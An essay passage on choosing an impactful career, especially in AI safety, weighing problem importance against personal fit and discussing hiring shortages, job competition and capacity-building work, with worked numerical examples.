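If judgment matters this much, it is worth investigating further, but only where the answer could change a decision. Kwa suggests that Ana should probably spend a year working out whether she would make a good charity founder, or whether she cares about chickens, because the answer to either question could add a multiplier. She shouldn't spend a year choosing between two careers with similar impact.

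Suppose someone with a 40-year career ahead of them spends three months trying out a different path. If they achieve nothing else in that time, the trial costs 0.25/40, or about 0.6% of the career. If there is a probability p that the trial leads them to a path m times as good, its expected benefit, as a share of the baseline career, is

p × (m − 1)

A 5% chance of a path 10 times as good is therefore worth 0.05 × 9 = 45% of the baseline. The trial would break even with a chance of about 1 in 1,400. The trial loses more output if, as Putz argues, the lost time comes off the end of a career, when people are most productive. If output grows as the square of hours, the loss doubles to about 1.2%, still far below 45%.

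Investigating is worth much less when two careers are similar. If one is 5% better and Ana would otherwise pick at random, learning which is better gains her 2.5% of a career on average. A full year of investigation takes up 2.5% of her career, so she gains nothing overall even if it gives her a certain answer. If the careers differ by only 2%, spending the year leaves her worse off.

The 45% assumes that the trial gives the right answer. Suppose it identifies only half the cases in which the new path is 10 times better, and in one in ten of the other cases it leads someone to switch to a path half as good as their old one. The benefit then falls to about 18%. The 10x estimate is also uncertain and may need discounting. If it shrinks to 3x, the benefit of a perfectly reliable trial is 10%. Both benefits are still far larger than the loss of three months' work.

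The analyst at the literacy charity can use the same reasoning to decide what to find out. After discounting, the job at the net charity looked about 9.5 times as good as her own. She would take it whether the true figure were 5 or 10, so she has little reason to refine the estimate. She would stay only if she learned something that cut the estimate by a factor of about ten, for example that the nets often fail to reach the villages or that she would be very bad at the work. Kwa counts networking as a way of gathering information, and a few conversations with people who have worked with the charity might answer both questions before she needs a three-month trial.

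## Weighing personal fit against importance in AI safety

The analyst's decision was easy because the net charity was so far ahead that her weaker fit for health work hardly mattered. The choice is often closer in AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. People entering the field have to weigh the work that looks most important against the work they would do best.

### The break-even rule

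Call the first two factors in the formula from 80,000 Hours, pressingness times opportunity effectiveness, a job's importance. For any one person, job A then does more good than job B when

importance of A / importance of B > fit for B / fit for A

Someone should therefore switch to the more important work unless their advantage in fit elsewhere is larger than its advantage in importance.

Suppose a manager at a hospital charity believes that AI safety is 10 times as pressing as her current problem. She could move to a safety research job with the same opportunity effectiveness as her current job, but she is four times as good a fit for the current one. On these numbers, moving would still give her 10/4 = 2.5 times as much impact.

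In a second invented case, the same manager chooses between two jobs within AI safety, one in research and one in operations (hiring, budgets and everything else that keeps an organisation running). Pressingness cancels out because both jobs address the same problem. If operations has half the opportunity effectiveness of research but she is five times as good a fit for it, the operations job is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 times as good as the research job. It is also 6.25 times as good as staying at the hospital charity.

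The 10x is the least certain of these numbers. If she discounts it to its square root, about 3.2, it no longer outweighs her fourfold advantage in fit at her current job, so she shouldn't leave for the research job. Moving to operations would still be about twice as good as staying.

A big enough difference in how much someone can contribute outweighs even a very large gap in importance between problems. 80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver of your impact* describes a person choosing between a senior post in international development policy and an entry-level job in emerging technology policy. The advisers recommended the senior post because it suited the person better and they thought the person could contribute about 100 times as much there. They recommended it even though they think work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's whole future, does perhaps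 10 to 100 times as much good as work on global poverty. Someone without that seniority would have had a much smaller advantage in development policy to offset the gap.

### Starting from the problem or from the person

Trevor Levin, who now works on AI governance at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argued in 2022 that people early in their careers should start from the most important work and rule it out only if they have strong reasons to think they are a poor fit. He put technical AI safety research at the top, partly because only 100 to 200 people were doing it full time. He advised people to rank career paths by how much good they would do if they turned out to be very good at them, and then work down the list.

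Levin accepted several reasons for skipping research, such as weak quantitative skills, a current job too valuable to leave, or signs of exceptional promise elsewhere. But he thought people usually ruled themselves out for much weaker reasons. They compared themselves with the researchers they had met, concluded that their own strengths lay in policy or philosophy, and stuck to what they already did well. He argued that adding 0.01% to the world's technical research does more good than adding 0.1% to its policy and philosophy work if technical research is more than 10 times as valuable.

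In May 2023 Levin withdrew his conclusion but kept most of the reasoning. Governance now seemed more tractable to him, and alignment research (technical work on making AI systems do what people intend) seemed less tractable. He thought most people early in their careers should try to contribute to AI governance, unless they had exceptional talent for alignment research or were a very strong fit for something else.

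In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI, tells people to choose among roles mainly by fit, which he describes as a combination of what they are really good at and really enjoy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. He thinks the difference between a great fit and a mediocre one "swamps other differences" in impact between most pairs of AGI safety jobs. He gives no figures for this, but it is plausible given how widely performance varies in research.

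The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Ngo's advice is for people who already agree that AGI safety is where they could have the most impact, so they have chosen a problem before they consider fit. Importance varies most between problems, and Levin's method works best for choosing between them. Roles on the same problem usually differ less in importance, so a difference in fit can determine which one to choose.

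They do disagree about roles within the field. Levin ranked technical research first in 2022 and governance first about a year later. People shouldn't take a job they would do badly because of a ranking that can reverse that quickly. But importance does matter when they choose what to work on within a role. Ngo himself thinks one plan for governing AI could be 10 or 100 times as effective as another, so a well-suited policy researcher can still miss a large multiplier by working on the wrong plan.

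The student in the comments on *Effectiveness is a Conjunction of Multipliers* who drops economic policy for AI policy has an easier choice than most. Much of what makes someone good at economic policy, such as knowing how Congress works and writing clear memos, is just as useful in AI policy. The jobs are also similar, so the choice depends mostly on how pressing each problem is. If AI policy is 10 times as pressing and he is only half as good at it, he still has 5 times the impact. 80,000 Hours gives a real example of a woman in health policy who made a similar switch, to working on AI and health.

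### What employers are short of

The break-even rule compares jobs as if a person could pick any of them, but AI safety employers turn most applicants away. They also find some kinds of people much harder to hire than others.

In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs a fellowship pairing new AI safety researchers with mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, so even organisations with money to spend look for people who need almost no supervision. When judging candidates, they rely most on having worked with the person themselves or on a strong recommendation from a colleague they trust.

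The interviewees expected AI to raise the bar further. Senior engineers notice when an AI agent writes badly designed code, while juniors often accept it. Employers currently want researchers who can run experiments quickly on an existing agenda, but they expect to need fewer juniors for this work within two to five years. They expect research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and scope them without constant guidance, to become more valuable. Someone assessing their fit for research should therefore give less weight to how fast they code and more to how well they choose questions.

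MATS Research presents these findings as a synthesis of impressions, and only a few of the interviews were about governance. A reader who asked how well a similar 2024 report had held up was told that nobody had formally checked, but that its predictions seemed to have pointed in the right direction.

Newcomers may find it easier to get work outside technical research. 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, and several thought that talent or one to three years of building a relevant skill, plus a short course or fellowship, could be enough. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, lists the people they found hardest to hire: chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Barnes doesn't report how many leaders gave each answer, and 80,000 Hours chose whom to ask.

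In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support people entering the field, described a shortage of generalists, such as programme managers, recruiters, founders and chiefs of staff. Research openings often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Non-research openings may draw hundreds of applications, but often no more than five applicants meet the core requirements. The two organisations expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026 and non-research fellowships to train about 300.

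The applicants who fall short mostly lack knowledge of the field or commitment to its aims. Kairos and Constellation say that employers can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but a programme manager must know AI safety well enough to spot a good opportunity. The hospital manager's fivefold advantage in operations therefore depends on her learning the field first, since without that knowledge she could be one of the hundreds of applicants whom employers reject.

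Kairos and Constellation based their account on hiring experience and conversations with about 30 senior leaders, and they published it to announce a training programme for generalists. Other accounts agree but aren't fully independent. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career review from 2026, repeats their estimates of the number of fellows. It adds that a policy institute received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few from qualified people when it advertised a job helping to run the fellowship. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours cited his organisation's surveys, in which many employers named operations as a bottleneck.

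*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts on hiring, found the same shortage of generalists but warned that most of its evidence came from a few people and organisations. It found almost no public information about what governance organisations need, so people who follow Levin's later advice will have to ask those organisations directly.

### Competing for the same job

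Competition changes the sum in two ways. You may not get the job, and if you do, someone else would usually have done it without you. The expected gain from applying is roughly

chance of getting the job × (good you would do − good the next-best candidate would do)

The following figures are invented, for a graduate who could apply for either of two jobs.

| | Research | Programme management |
|---|---|---|
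| Good she would do | 10 | 5 |
| Good the next-best candidate would do | 9 | 1 |
| Difference she makes | 1 | 4 |
| Chance of getting the job | 5% | 20% |
| Expected gain | 0.05 | 0.8 |

She would do twice as much good in research as in programme management, but after allowing for competition, programme management is 16 times as good as research.

The table exaggerates the difference if the runner-up goes on to do equally good work elsewhere in AI safety. If both runners-up take jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty, the graduate adds the full 10 or 5 units, and the expected gains are 0.5 for research and 1.0 for programme management. Programme management is still better, but only by a factor of two. Mentors are so scarce that a junior researcher who loses out may not find another post, so the table's calculation is probably more accurate for research.

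The gap between candidates can also be a reason to apply. According to 80,000 Hours, usually only a small fraction of applicants have what an employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers. The best candidate for a post may therefore be much better than the second best, especially at senior levels.

Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of 20 fellowships would have a 46% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.97^20). Real chances aren't independent, because a weak application will fail almost everywhere. But reviewers have little time for each application, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. One rejection is therefore weak evidence of poor fit, though repeated rejections from programmes that looked closely at the applicant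 are stronger evidence.

Someone who is good at several jobs should also consider what everyone else can do. According to the EA Forum's entry on *personal fit*, when people coordinate, someone can do more for the community in a job that fits them less well. A strong researcher who is also a decent manager may be more useful as a manager if many others can do the research but hardly anyone can manage it.

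### Capacity-building

Asya Bergal takes this reasoning further in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (March 2026). Capacity-building, also called field-building, means bringing people into a field or making those already there more productive. Bergal thinks many people who would only just get research or policy jobs at organisations such as METR, RAND and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help start capacity-building organisations, and would have more impact that way.

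Bergal's basic argument is that if you spend a short time persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for the rest of their career, you nearly double your lifetime impact. She says this depends on how good your own direct work would have been and how easily you can persuade people as talented as you are. Most of her evidence is about persuasion. She has no rigorous way to compare the value of persuasion with that of direct work, and relies on her own and her colleagues' intuitions.

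In 2023 her team at Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The team asked them to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. The most common answers were university groups (25%), 80,000 Hours (20%) and EA conferences (12%).

Bergal warns that the sample may be unrepresentative, since the team found some respondents through capacity-building organisations. Respondents also knew that a funder of such organisations was asking, and their answers mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022. The survey covered only people who had entered the field or were likely to, so it can't show how many would have entered anyway, or how many attended the same groups and conferences and then did something else.

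80,000 Hours tries to allow for this with figures from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Nearly 1,000 of its more than 7,000 students now have full-time jobs in the field. If the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to enter it, BlueDot's team of seven has added the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, or about 14 per team member. The 10% is an assumption, and at 1% the result would be 1.4 per team member. Some of those recruits may also have taken supervised places that people just as good would have filled, in which case they added little. Programmes that produce mentors, managers or generalists mostly avoid this problem.

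Levin was more doubtful in 2022. Someone who spends 5% of their career on recruiting needs to add 0.05 of a career as good as their own to make up for that time. He argued that three ordinary recruits might not add up to even that much, because a few people do most of the good. Like Putz, he thought that someone who delays their career by a year might lose its last year rather than its first. A commenter modelled this with productivity rising 30% a year to a peak of 100 times its starting level, and a 5% chance each year that AI makes all later work pointless. Under those assumptions, a year's delay reduces a person's lifetime impact by 6.6%, compared with 2.5% if every year of a 40-year career counted equally.

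By 2026 Levin was among those who had endorsed Bergal's post. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, didn't know how many marginal hires could do what she describes, but thought those who could should strongly consider it. So fit matters here too. Bergal looks for people who are entrepreneurial, socially skilled, good at operations or good at explaining the subject. A researcher with none of these strengths would probably do more good by staying in research.

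One objection is that beginners may not have enough time to become useful researchers. A commenter guessed that about half of the people who started on AI safety in the following year would never become as good at research as AI systems, and already favored putting less effort into attracting beginners. Bergal replied that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved, though she accepted that short timelines weaken the case for working with school pupils. The commenter agreed that the objection applies much less to policy and communications.

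Capacity-building could also bring the danger closer by supplying staff to companies that are making AI more capable. Two commenters cited data on MATS alumni. One reported that 49% were working on alignment or control and 1.4% on capabilities. The other reported a ratio of eight safety jobs to one capabilities job. At that ratio, a programme does net harm only if an extra capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as an extra safety researcher does good.

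Headcounts can miss rare but very large effects. One commenter argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk, and that capacity-building has probably done more harm than good so far if those companies are counted among its effects. Others replied that capacity-building should then also get credit for the whole movement that takes these risks seriously. They added that AI now attracts so much money and talent that a few extra recruits will speed up its development far less than those companies did.

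Bergal's best guess is that the overall effect has been very positive, even counting the damage done by Bankman-Fried. She suggests judging each project by the particular people it affects, since someone who doubts the value of one programme can still have good reason to work on another.
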